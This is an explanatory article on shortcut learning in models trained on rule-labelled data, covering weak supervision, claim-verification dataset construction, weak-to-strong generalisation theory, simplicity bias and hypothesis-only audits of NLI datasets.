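# Shortcut learning from heuristically labelled training data, and the mutation tests that reveal it

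## How rules label training data, and what a shortcut is

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples that come with the right answer, called a label. Training often needs more labels than people can practically write by hand, so developers write rules that assign them automatically. This is a form of weak supervision, which means training on labels that come from rules, databases or other models instead of careful human annotation. Such a rule is called a labelling rule (usually "labelling function" in research papers), and the label it assigns is a weak label, which may be wrong.

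In weak supervision, a rule that builds or labels thousands of examples in the same way tends to leave a regularity in them, and a model can score well by picking up the regularity without learning the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Ordinary test scores rarely reveal it, because developers usually draw the test examples from the same pool as the training examples. A mutation test can reveal it by changing the model's input in a controlled way. The tester knows in advance how the change affects the correct answer, and checks whether the model responds accordingly. The problem is easy to see in claim verification, the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, because developers often build both the claims and the evidence by rule.

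### Why developers label by rule

Hand labelling is slow. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built a set of 185,445 claims about the contents of Wikipedia with a trained team of 50 people. They advised the annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes judging each claim. Even at two minutes each, judging every claim once would take about 6,200 hours.

Specialised material costs more to label because only experts can judge it, and cheaper annotators do not always produce reliable labels. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences from machine-written summaries matched the source articles. The workers agreed so little that the researchers considered the labels unreliable.

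Labels also go out of date. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a team at Google that widened a product category to include accessories and parts. Everything that annotators had marked as outside the category had to be relabelled or discarded. One developer wrote eight labelling rules instead. For another Google classifier, a model trained on 684,000 items labelled by ten rules was as good as one trained on 80,000 hand labels, though one trained on 175,000 hand labels did somewhat better.

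How much hand labelling the rules save depends on the task. Earlier work had found that models trained on as few as 50 hand labels could match some weakly supervised models on many standard benchmarks. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that a small number of hand labels is often enough on such benchmarks, with fewer than 200 needed on four of six. But on two tasks with more categories, matching the weakly supervised models took more than 1,000 hand labels.

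### From rules to a trained model

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gave the practice its now usual form. In its running example, the task is to decide whether a sentence that mentions a gene and a disease states that the gene causes the disease. The user writes three short programs. The first looks the pair up in an existing database, which gives fairly accurate labels for a few sentences. The second uses a looser heuristic that labels many more sentences but makes more mistakes, and the third combines the two approaches. Each program returns 1 for "yes", −1 for "no" or 0 to abstain.

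Almost anything that outputs a label can serve as a labelling rule. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists keyword patterns, databases, models trained for related tasks, off-the-shelf text tools and individual crowd workers. The developer runs every rule over every unlabelled example, producing a table of votes with a row for each example and a column for each rule.

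The votes overlap and conflict, and the simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Data programming instead estimates how much to trust each rule. In its basic version, rule *i* votes on an example with probability β*ᵢ* and, when it votes, is right with probability α*ᵢ*. This version assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that the rules err independently of one another. Because the true labels are unknown, the fitting procedure allows for both possible answers for each example and searches for the values of α and β that make the whole table of votes most probable. In practice, a rule that often disagrees with the others tends to get a low α.

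Suppose the procedure has settled on accuracies of 0.9 for rule A and 0.8 for rule B. On some sentence A votes "yes", B votes "no" and every other rule abstains. A majority vote would be tied. Under the model, the probability of "yes" is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

If another rule with accuracy 0.8 also votes "no", the figure drops to 0.36 and the weak label flips.

The last step is to train an ordinary model, often called the end model, on the examples and their combined labels. In the tied case above, training weights the error against "yes" by 0.69 and the error against "no" by 0.31. The end model's input is the text without the votes, so in principle it can go beyond the rules. Bach and colleagues give the example of recognising synonyms for the keywords that the rules look for. The end model can also just reproduce the rules, and theory can partly identify the conditions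 that determine which happens.

The accuracy estimates rely on agreement between rules, but rules can agree because they all respond to the same surface cue. This weakness matters for shortcuts because when every rule favours the same cue, nothing in the table of votes reveals it. Ratner and colleagues let users declare dependencies between rules. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) warn in *Language Models in the Loop* that programmed heuristics may make more systematic errors than human annotators.

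### Related ways of making labels

Distant supervision is older than data programming and uses a database as the only labelling rule. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, took pairs of names from Freebase, a large online database of facts, and collected the Wikipedia sentences that contained both names. They treated each sentence as possible evidence for the relation recorded in Freebase. For example, Freebase might list Nantes as a place in France. A sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France would then enter the training data for "location contains location" because it contains both names, even though it gives no information about where Nantes is.

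Language models now do some of this work. Smith and colleagues turn a prompt into a labelling rule. To find spam, they ask a model whether a comment asks the reader to do something. They count "yes" as a vote for spam and any other reply as an abstention. In *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), code-generating models write the rule programs. *SALUS* (2026) applies labelling rules to the output of several AI agents to find annotation errors in benchmarks that pair questions with database queries.

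Developers also make synthetic negatives by starting with the label and creating an example to fit it, rather than labelling an existing example. For instance, they might change a number in a true sentence to make it false. Much of the rule-built data for claim verification is made this way. The rule then determines the example's text as well as its label, so there are far more ways for it to leave detectable patterns.

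### Claim verification and its three labels

Claim verification means deciding whether given evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to settle it. The label for the last outcome is "not enough information", or NEI.

Thorne and colleagues discuss whether a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer refutes the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Under the FEVER guidelines, the correct label was NEI (not enough info), because a person can hold two citizenships, though many readers would call the claim refuted. A sentence reporting that Shakira was denied Canadian citizenship would refute it. The original sentence does support the claim that Shakira is a singer.

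The label therefore applies to the claim and evidence as a pair, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) defines the task this way. A true claim is labelled NEI when the evidence given with it is insufficient, and false evidence can still support a claim.

Natural language inference (NLI) is closely related to claim verification. The task is to decide whether a premise text entails a hypothesis text, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The evidence corresponds to the premise and the claim to the hypothesis. According to Thorne and colleagues, the main difference is that an NLI example comes with its premise, while a full verification system has to find its evidence in a large collection of documents. Once the evidence is found, the two tasks are nearly the same, and researchers move models and tests freely between them. The NLI label for an open case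 is "neutral". Like NEI, it is a finding about the texts and should not be used as a catch-all. The instructions for the label checker in *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, state this explicitly.

NEI examples are awkward to build because NEI claims, unlike the supported and refuted claims in FEVER, had no evidence for annotators to record and so nothing to be paired with in training. Thorne and colleagues paired them with either a sentence from the Wikipedia page that best matched the claim or a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. According to Qiu and colleagues, other developers have used an empty evidence field, an off-topic passage, a search result that shares many words with the claim without settling it, or an uninformative sentence from a document that the claim cites. All of these very different pairs can end up under the same label.

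### Two datasets built by rule

*MULTIVERS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to judge scientific claims against the abstracts of research papers. Expert labels for such claims are expensive, so before using any, the researchers trained the model on FEVER and two scientific collections that they converted by rule.

The larger of the two, PubMedQA, gave 58,370 claims. It contains papers whose titles are statements, such as one stating that vitamin B6 supplements increase immune responses in critically ill patients. The rule uses the title as the claim and the paper's abstract as the evidence, on the assumption that the abstract supports the title. To make refuted claims, the rule finds titles with phrases such as "does not" or "are not" and removes the negation. For example, "Smoking does not cause cancer" becomes "smoking causes cancer", which the abstract contradicts.

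The other collection, Evidence Inference, supplied 7,395 claims. Its records come from reports of clinical trials, and each record lists a treatment, a comparison, an outcome and the direction of the effect. Templates turn a record into a sentence, such as "metronidazole decreases pre-term birth relative to placebo". Replacing "decreases" with "increases" produces a refuted claim. During this stage of training, the researchers also paired each claim with four abstracts that contained no evidence about it.

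The title rule removes negations and never adds them, so a PubMedQA claim that still contains "does not" is very unlikely to be labelled refuted. A model could use this pattern to predict the label without reading the abstract.

Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC to detect factual errors in machine-written summaries. Each training example pairs a news article with a claim and is labelled consistent or inconsistent. To make consistent examples, they paired an article with a random sentence from it. They made more by machine-translating the sentence into another language and back, which changes the wording and should keep the meaning. They then made inconsistent examples by editing these claims: swapping a name or number for another from the same article, exchanging one pronoun for another, or adding or removing a "not". In one example, a lien of $12.6 million becomes one of $3.45 million.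 They chose these edits after studying what summarisation models get wrong, which is mostly names, numbers and pronouns. They also duplicated or deleted random words in the claims so that the model would learn to tolerate clumsy text. The final training set had 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them inconsistent.

FactCC keeps the unedited sentence among its consistent examples, so claims under both labels share most of their words with the article, and the amount of shared wording reveals little about the label. The edits may still leave other traces. The name swap treats people, places and institutions as interchangeable, and one published example replaces the football coach Guy Luzon with "Bordeaux", which looks wrong even to a reader who has never seen the article.

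### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data built like the training set but fails on data where the rule no longer matches the intended task. This is the usual definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), and recent work such as *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, still relies on it. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which the model fits its training examples but fails even on new examples built the same way.

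Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. A network can tell them apart by shape, as a person would. It can also use their position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All of these rules work on new pictures with the same layout, so a test on such pictures can't show which one the network has learned, but a test with the objects moved can.

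Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what the model is meant to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. A model that uses the background is taking a shortcut if the aim is to classify the birds by their physical traits, but it is using the right feature if the aim is to classify them by habitat.

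Discussions of rule-labelled data often run together wrong labels, construction artifacts and reliance on those artifacts, and they need different evidence and different remedies.

A wrong label is an error in an individual example, like the sentence about the Edict of Nantes. Such errors can be very common. A program generated the refuted claims in COVIDFact, a set of claims about COVID-19, by replacing words in the original claims. Wadden and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found that only about a third were actually refuted. In one case, the program had changed "immunity is maintained at 6 months" to "6 weeks", but the original claim implies the new one.

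A construction artifact is a regularity in the data that is linked to the label and exists because of how the examples were built. It can occur even when every label is correct. For example, a random Wikipedia sentence hardly ever settles a claim, so NEI is nearly always the right label for such a pair, but a model can identify the pair from the change of topic alone. Some misleading correlations, such as the one between cows and grass, exist in the world before anyone collects data. Construction artifacts belong to the group that the 2024 survey calls sampling-induced. The survey's example is a photographer's signature that appears only on the pictures of waterbirds.

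Reliance on a shortcut is a property of the trained model. A dataset may contain a shortcut that a given model does not use, so Geirhos and colleagues treat shortcut opportunities in a dataset separately from the decision rule a network learns. Finding an artifact of how the dataset was constructed does not establish that any model uses it, and correcting every wrong label can leave the artifact in place.

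### A small invented dataset

In the following invented dataset, documents contain sentences that cite other passages, and three rules turn these sentences into training pairs. Lexical overlap here means the share of the claim's words that also occur in the evidence.

| Label | Rule | Claim | Evidence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Pair a sentence with the passage it cites | The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles a day. | The county engineer's report for 1931 records the opening of the Harrow bridge, with daily traffic of 4,000 vehicles. | 6 of 12 words (50%) |
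| Refuted | Copy a sentence, change one number or name, and use the original as evidence | The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 9,000 vehicles a day. | The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles a day. | 11 of 12 words (92%) |
| Not enough information | Pair a sentence with a random passage | The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles a day. | Barley prices fell again in the northern markets. | 2 of 12 words (17%) |

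Each rule resembles a method used to build real datasets. SciFact takes its claims from sentences that cite research papers, and annotators checked them by hand against the cited abstracts. Changing a number resembles FactCC's edits, and *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes false claims with a single altered element as common in existing verification benchmarks. Using a random passage is one of the two FEVER methods.

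Suppose that every label in the invented set is correct and that the whole set follows the table's pattern. Overlap is below 30% for NEI pairs, between 40% and 70% for supported pairs, and above 85% for refuted pairs. Then overlap alone determines the label. A program that counts shared words and applies two cut-offs, say at 35% and 80%, labels every pair correctly without using the meaning of "bridge" or identifying which word changed.

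A model that compares the claim with the evidence also gets every pair right. If the developer sets aside a random tenth of the pairs as a test set, both models score 100% on it, and a manual check of the labels finds no errors. Training may well favour the word count because it is the simpler rule to learn.

This dataset contains no exact copies, and every near-copy is labelled refuted. FactCC, by contrast, includes unedited copies under its "consistent" label. A sentence paired with itself has a word overlap of 100%, so counting shared words labels it refuted, although any statement supports itself. The identical-span test gives a model such a pair.

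## Theory: when a model copies the rule and when it improves on it

A model trained on weak labels may reproduce the labelling rule, mistakes included, or it may become more accurate than the labels. The outcome depends first on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a task has two labels, and each training label had a 20% chance of being flipped at random, regardless of the example's text. A model that always predicts the true label then agrees with 80% of the training labels. If it predicted the opposite for some kind of input, it would agree with only 20% of the labels on those inputs. Predicting the true label is therefore the best way to match even the noisy labels.

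Now suppose a fixed rule assigned the labels and is right for 80% of inputs. It makes the same mistake every time it is applied to the same input, so the best predictor of these labels is the rule itself. The table compares scores on the true labels with scores on held-out data, which the developer labelled in the same way but kept out of training.

| Source of the labels | Model | Score on held-out weak labels | Score on true labels |
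|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips (20%) | Predicts the true label | 80% | 100% |
| Fixed rule (80% right) | Copies the rule | 100% | 80% |
| Fixed rule (80% right) | Corrects half of the rule's mistakes | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed rule (80% right) | Predicts the true label | 80% | 100% |

With a fixed rule, the usual test on held-out weak labels gives the worse model the higher score. Each of the rule's mistakes that a model corrects lowers its score on those labels by as much as it raises its score on the true ones, so a developer who picks the version with the highest held-out score will pick the model that copies the rule. In the invented bridge dataset every label was correct, so the word count and the careful comparison scored the same.

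Random errors do surprisingly little harm. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that with *K* labels and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the true label stays the most common until the error rate reaches (*K* − 1)/*K*. Claim verification has three labels, so the limit is two-thirds. At an error rate of 60%, for example, 40% of the labels are right and each of the two wrong labels gets 30%. The limit is lower when some labels are more error-prone than others.

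Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, put both kinds of error on one scale. Let η be the probability that the true label of a given input is "yes", and η̃ the probability that its label in the data is "yes". For two labels, their relative signal strength is

(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½), or zero if this is negative.

For an input whose true label is certainly "yes", randomly flipping 20% of labels gives a signal of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This is weaker than the signal from clean labels, but it still favours the correct label, and more data can make up for the loss. A fixed rule gives a signal of 1 wherever it is right and 0 wherever it is wrong.

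More data cannot make up for inputs where the signal is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that if up to a share ε of inputs are like this, no training method that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error below ε(*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of labels. With two labels and ε = 20%, this bound is 10 percentage points, the same extra error a model would have if it could identify those inputs and guessed on them. Training on the labels as they are guarantees an extra error of at most 20 points, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. These are worst-case results, so a model may do better when the data have some helpful structure.

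### How a model can correct its labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe one such structure. They study a model, the student, that learns from the output of a rule or a weaker model, the teacher. The student can improve on the teacher by correcting wrong weak labels and by labelling examples on which the teacher abstained. Earlier theory mostly did not account for either. The error guarantee in the original data programming paper, for example, assumes that the text adds no information about the true label once the weak label is known, which, as Lang and colleagues point out, would make training a model on the text pointless.

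Their example is a rule for film reviews. It labels a review "positive" if it contains "incredible" and "negative" if it contains "horrible", and it abstains on the rest. One possible student is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. This student fits the weak labels perfectly, repeats all their mistakes and cannot tell positive reviews from negative ones when neither word appears.

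A student that represents meaning has a harder time fitting the rule's mistakes. For example, the rule labels "an incredible waste of two hours" positive but labels its paraphrase, "a horrible waste of two hours", negative. A student that treats the two sentences alike cannot match both labels. If it has learned from many similar reviews that the second is negative, it will also classify the first as negative, despite the positive label in its training data.

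The theorem expresses this as conditions on each text's neighbours, which can be its fluent paraphrases. The conditions apply separately to each true class, such as all the reviews that really are negative.

The rule has to be right about more than half of the examples it covers in each class. This condition fails if, say, most of the covered negative reviews use "incredible" sarcastically. Most of the covered examples in that class then have the wrong label, and agreement between neighbours would spread the error.

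The correctly labelled examples also need enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, a condition Lang and colleagues call expansion and measure with a number *c*. For any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that the student might get right, the set's neighbours must make up a share of the wrongly labelled examples that is more than *c* times the set's share of the correctly labelled ones. The condition fails when the wrongly labelled examples have no correctly labelled neighbours. If a rule mislabels every review of a silent film, no paraphrase connects those reviews to correctly labelled reviews of other films, and the student can learn the whole group as an exception.

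Robustness requires the student to give most texts the same answer it gives most of their neighbours. The bag-of-words copy fails this condition because replacing one word can reverse its answer. An early version of the theory required near-perfect consistency across neighbours, but Lang and colleagues prove a version that requires consistency only on average.

Finally, the student must fit the weak labels reasonably well. Without this condition, a student that called every review positive would qualify as perfectly robust.

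If the conditions hold, the student's true error on the covered examples of a class is at most

*d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*) + 2α*u*/(1 − 2α),

where α is the rule's error rate in that class, *d* is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and *u* is the share on which it is not robust. Suppose the rule is wrong 20% of the time, *c* is 0.8, the student disagrees with 18% of the weak labels and it is robust everywhere. The bound is 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.14, so the student is wrong at most 14% of the time. A tighter version of the theorem gives 7%. On held-out weak labels the same student scores 82%, well behind a perfect copy of the rule.

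For the guarantee to hold on examples that no rule covers, every sizeable group of them that the student might get wrong needs neighbours among the correctly labelled covered examples. For the tighter guarantee, groups that it might get right also need neighbours among the wrongly labelled covered examples. In the reviews, the uncovered "a dreadful film" has the covered neighbour "a horrible film", so what the student learned about the second carries over to the first. The guarantee fails for a kind of text that no rule covers, either directly or through a paraphrase, such as reviews in another language when all the rules use English keywords.

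Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with a rule that counted which of the two words occurred more often. The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%, even in the worst of five training runs. On the covered positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so the student made no overall correction there. The measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, which gave error bounds of 5% and 37%. The theory therefore distinguished the class where the student improved on the rule from the class where it didn't. On reviews that the rule did not cover, the student was wrong 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29%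 for positive ones, much better than guessing.

This is one small test, and the conditions are hard to check in practice. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers used a heuristic search. They generated neighbours with a paraphrase model and GPT-4. They also needed true labels to identify the wrong weak labels, and developers who rely on weak supervision usually have few true labels.

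### Which errors a model inherits

Other theoretical work covers weak-to-strong generalisation more broadly, meaning any case where a student outperforms the source of its labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simplified two-layer networks and find conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and others under which the student gains nothing. In a related setting, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that a student's error can fall with more data at the best possible rate even when its teacher's error does not fall at all.

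The teachers in these results are trained models, and their errors come from limited size or limited data. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations rely on the student having an advantage over such a teacher: greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), or training that stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. These advantages may not help when the teacher is a labelling rule. Stopping early works if the errors are harder to learn than the task, but a word count is easier to learn than a comparison of meanings, so a student whose training stops early may have learned only the count.

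*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows exactly how the outcome depends on the student for linear models. A student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of weak supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, because only the second group's largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. So the most accurate labelling rule need not be the best one to learn from. A rule with many scattered mistakes can train a better student than a rule with fewer mistakes that all follow one easily recognised cue.

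Unlabelled examples cannot show which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and supervisor outputs but different true labels. The student does worse than the first supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Without true labels, any method for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two. The same limit applies to methods that estimate each rule's accuracy from agreement between rules. Li and Cai show that a modest number of clean labels can supply the missing information, an approach also tested in later experiments with real models.

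Shortcuts in the data make improvement less certain. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers data in which most examples follow a misleading pattern, such as cows on grass, and a minority break it, such as cows in a desert. The teacher learns from a small labelled set and then labels a larger set for the student. If the minority's share is the same in both sets, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough of these labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image datasets fit the prediction. Adding more rule-labelled examples may therefore not be enough for a model to improve on the rule.

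### Competency problems

An auditor has to decide which regularities count as artifacts before looking for what a model might copy. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict rule for tasks that require understanding language, under which any single feature that predicts the label is an artifact. It defines a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any one feature, such as the presence of a particular word, so all the information about the label lies in how the features combine.

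Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing", which occurs mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how often people choose the word, and a test of language understanding should remove that correlation.

They then model how biased collection produces such correlations. Suppose a feature is equally common under two labels, and the person building the dataset discards an example with probability *r* whenever the feature occurs with the second label. Of every two examples with the feature, one from each label, the first stays and the second stays with probability 1 − *r*. The share of the first label among examples with the feature is therefore

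*p* = 1 / (2 − *r*).

Without bias, *p* is 0.5. If *r* is 0.1, *p* is about 0.526. Human annotators may be only slightly biased, but a labelling rule can bring *r* close to 1, as the PubMedQA title rule does for "does not".

To decide whether a correlation is more than chance, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each feature:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of times the feature occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one-half for two balanced labels and one-third for three. The statistic is the number of standard errors between *p̂* and *p*₀.

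A word with the slight bias above carries the first label in 52.6% of its occurrences. If it occurs 100 times, *z* is 0.026/0.05, or about 0.5, which is well within chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, *z* is 0.026/0.005, or about 5.3. This exceeds the threshold of roughly 5 that Gardner and colleagues use, which is strict because they test about 28,000 words at once. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged but makes more biased features detectable, and the test finds many of them in real datasets.

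A word can have a high *z* and still be a poor shortcut. A word that occurs a million times with a share of 51% has a *z* of 20 but barely helps predict the label. Gardner and colleagues argue that mild correlations still influence models. They gave single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI, a large collection of natural language inference examples. The model gave each label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than on the 50 with the lowest. Single words are very unnatural inputs, as they acknowledge, so the result may not carry over to whole sentences.

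The test also covers only the features the auditor lists. A word-by-word test could miss the overlap pattern in the bridge dataset, although an auditor who thought to measure overlap would find it immediately.

The same analysis also reveals a risk in using synthetic negatives. Gardner and colleagues show that small edits to existing examples produce a new set without single-word artifacts if the edits change the label about half the time. Edits that change it every time reverse the original correlation, so if "amazing" was correlated with positive labels before, it is correlated with negative labels among the edited examples. Mixing the edited examples evenly with the originals would cancel the two correlations, but a developer who discards the originals keeps the reversed one. The words inserted by the edits may also introduce other artifacts.

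One objection to the definition is that some single features are legitimately informative. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing" and supposes that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. The definition treats the two words alike, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" normally leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers for whom "amazing" is generally an insult.

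Eisenstein also shows that few datasets could meet the standard. In a toy grammar for such sentences, the adjective and the verb phrase are both uninformative only if writers negate exactly half of their statements, whatever the sentiment. Each construction added to the grammar requires another such balance. He concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious, and that we can tell which correlations matter only from knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the label really does depend on many of the features that researchers call spurious.

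Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants to sort film reviews accurately should use the word "amazing" as a cue. Their strict view is easier to defend in claim verification, at least for cues in the claim alone. The label there applies to the claim and evidence together, so the claim alone should not determine it. A word in the claim may still correlate with the label, but that correlation reflects how someone chose the pairs.

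### Why training favours simple features

A dataset can contain a shortcut and still leave the full task learnable, but training tends to settle on simple features first, which researchers call simplicity bias. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut wins in a basic linear model if its strength, multiplied by 2*a* − 1, exceeds the strength of the genuine feature. Here *a* is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and strength is the size of the feature in the input. The shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine feature if it agrees with the label 95% of the time, but five times as strong if it agrees 60% of the time.

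*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for a small neural network. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither one predicts it alone, as in a competency problem. The third value is the shortcut, and it matches the label in nearly all training examples.

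The network starts to use the shortcut almost immediately, because that single value gives the weights a much larger initial push than the combination of the other two. Soon it classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. Training adjusts the weights mainly in response to errors, so these examples then have little effect, and those that contradict the shortcut are too rare to teach the network the real rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that this happens even with enough data for the network to learn the task if there were no shortcut. As the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it.

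The proof requires the contradicting examples to become vanishingly rare. In simulations with more of them, the network eventually learned the true rule and classified both groups correctly, but it also kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

The strength of the bias also depends on the network's design and the training method. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted a network's preference from one image feature to another by changing only its activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input. With enough training, though, the network still came to rely mainly on simple features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared methods for updating the weights, using images of digits with a telltale pixel. Standard gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, but when it was bright, a newer method called Muon did better because it learns several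 features at once.

Whether more data helps is the subject of *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost, the extra bits needed for each label that it predicts imperfectly. For *N* examples the total is

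fixed cost + *N* × running cost.

Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe plus an extra 0.1 bits per example, while the full rule takes 10,200 bits and no extra bits per example. The shortcut takes fewer bits in total up to 100,000 examples, and the full rule takes fewer beyond that. If the shortcut were less reliable and needed 0.5 extra bits per example, the switch would come at 20,000 examples.

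Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the network could use the digit's shape, its colour or a watermark. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features.

More data did not always make the networks more reliable. With enough examples, they switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which were hard to memorise but very informative. Similarly, a model trained on a large rule-built dataset could learn a complicated trace of the construction process that it would not have used if trained on a smaller one.

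In the bridge dataset, the word count predicts every label correctly. It therefore remains a simpler way to fit the labels than genuinely comparing claim and evidence, however many pairs the same three rules produce.

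## Audits of the data: what can be predicted without the evidence

An audit looks for construction artifacts in a dataset. The auditor withholds something the task should require, usually the evidence, and measures how well a simple predictor can still recover the labels. In claim verification, a predictor without the evidence should do little better than guessing, unless it has learned the relevant facts elsewhere.

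### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of the input, such as the claim without its evidence. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list the steps: choose which part to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. The auditor compares the result with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. If the model scores well above that baseline, the label is partly predictable from a part of the input that should not be enough to determine it.

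In 2018 several groups trained NLI models on the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 67% of the test examples in SNLI, against a majority baseline of 34%, and about 53% in the more varied MultiNLI, against a baseline of 35%.

The people who wrote these hypotheses were given the label first. For SNLI, crowd workers received a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They often made the description more general for the true sentence, added a purpose or cause for the possible one, and negated something for the false one. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example caption described two dogs running through a field,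 and the true sentence given for it was "There are animals outdoors." In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of audit on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. Four of the ten show how much the results vary:

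| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Best reported result with both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates from an older dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with the right or the wrong noun | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
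| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences, and workers labelled the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

On SPR, a model without the premise did better than the best published model that used it. But automatic construction does not always make labels predictable without the premise. The DPR program makes two versions of each sentence, one with the noun that the pronoun refers to and one with the wrong noun, so hypotheses under both labels look much the same. Poliak and colleagues found no general link between how a dataset was made and how well the hypothesis alone predicted the label.

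The problem persists when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis reach high accuracy on NLI data written by three models. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also worked much better on the other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some patterns.

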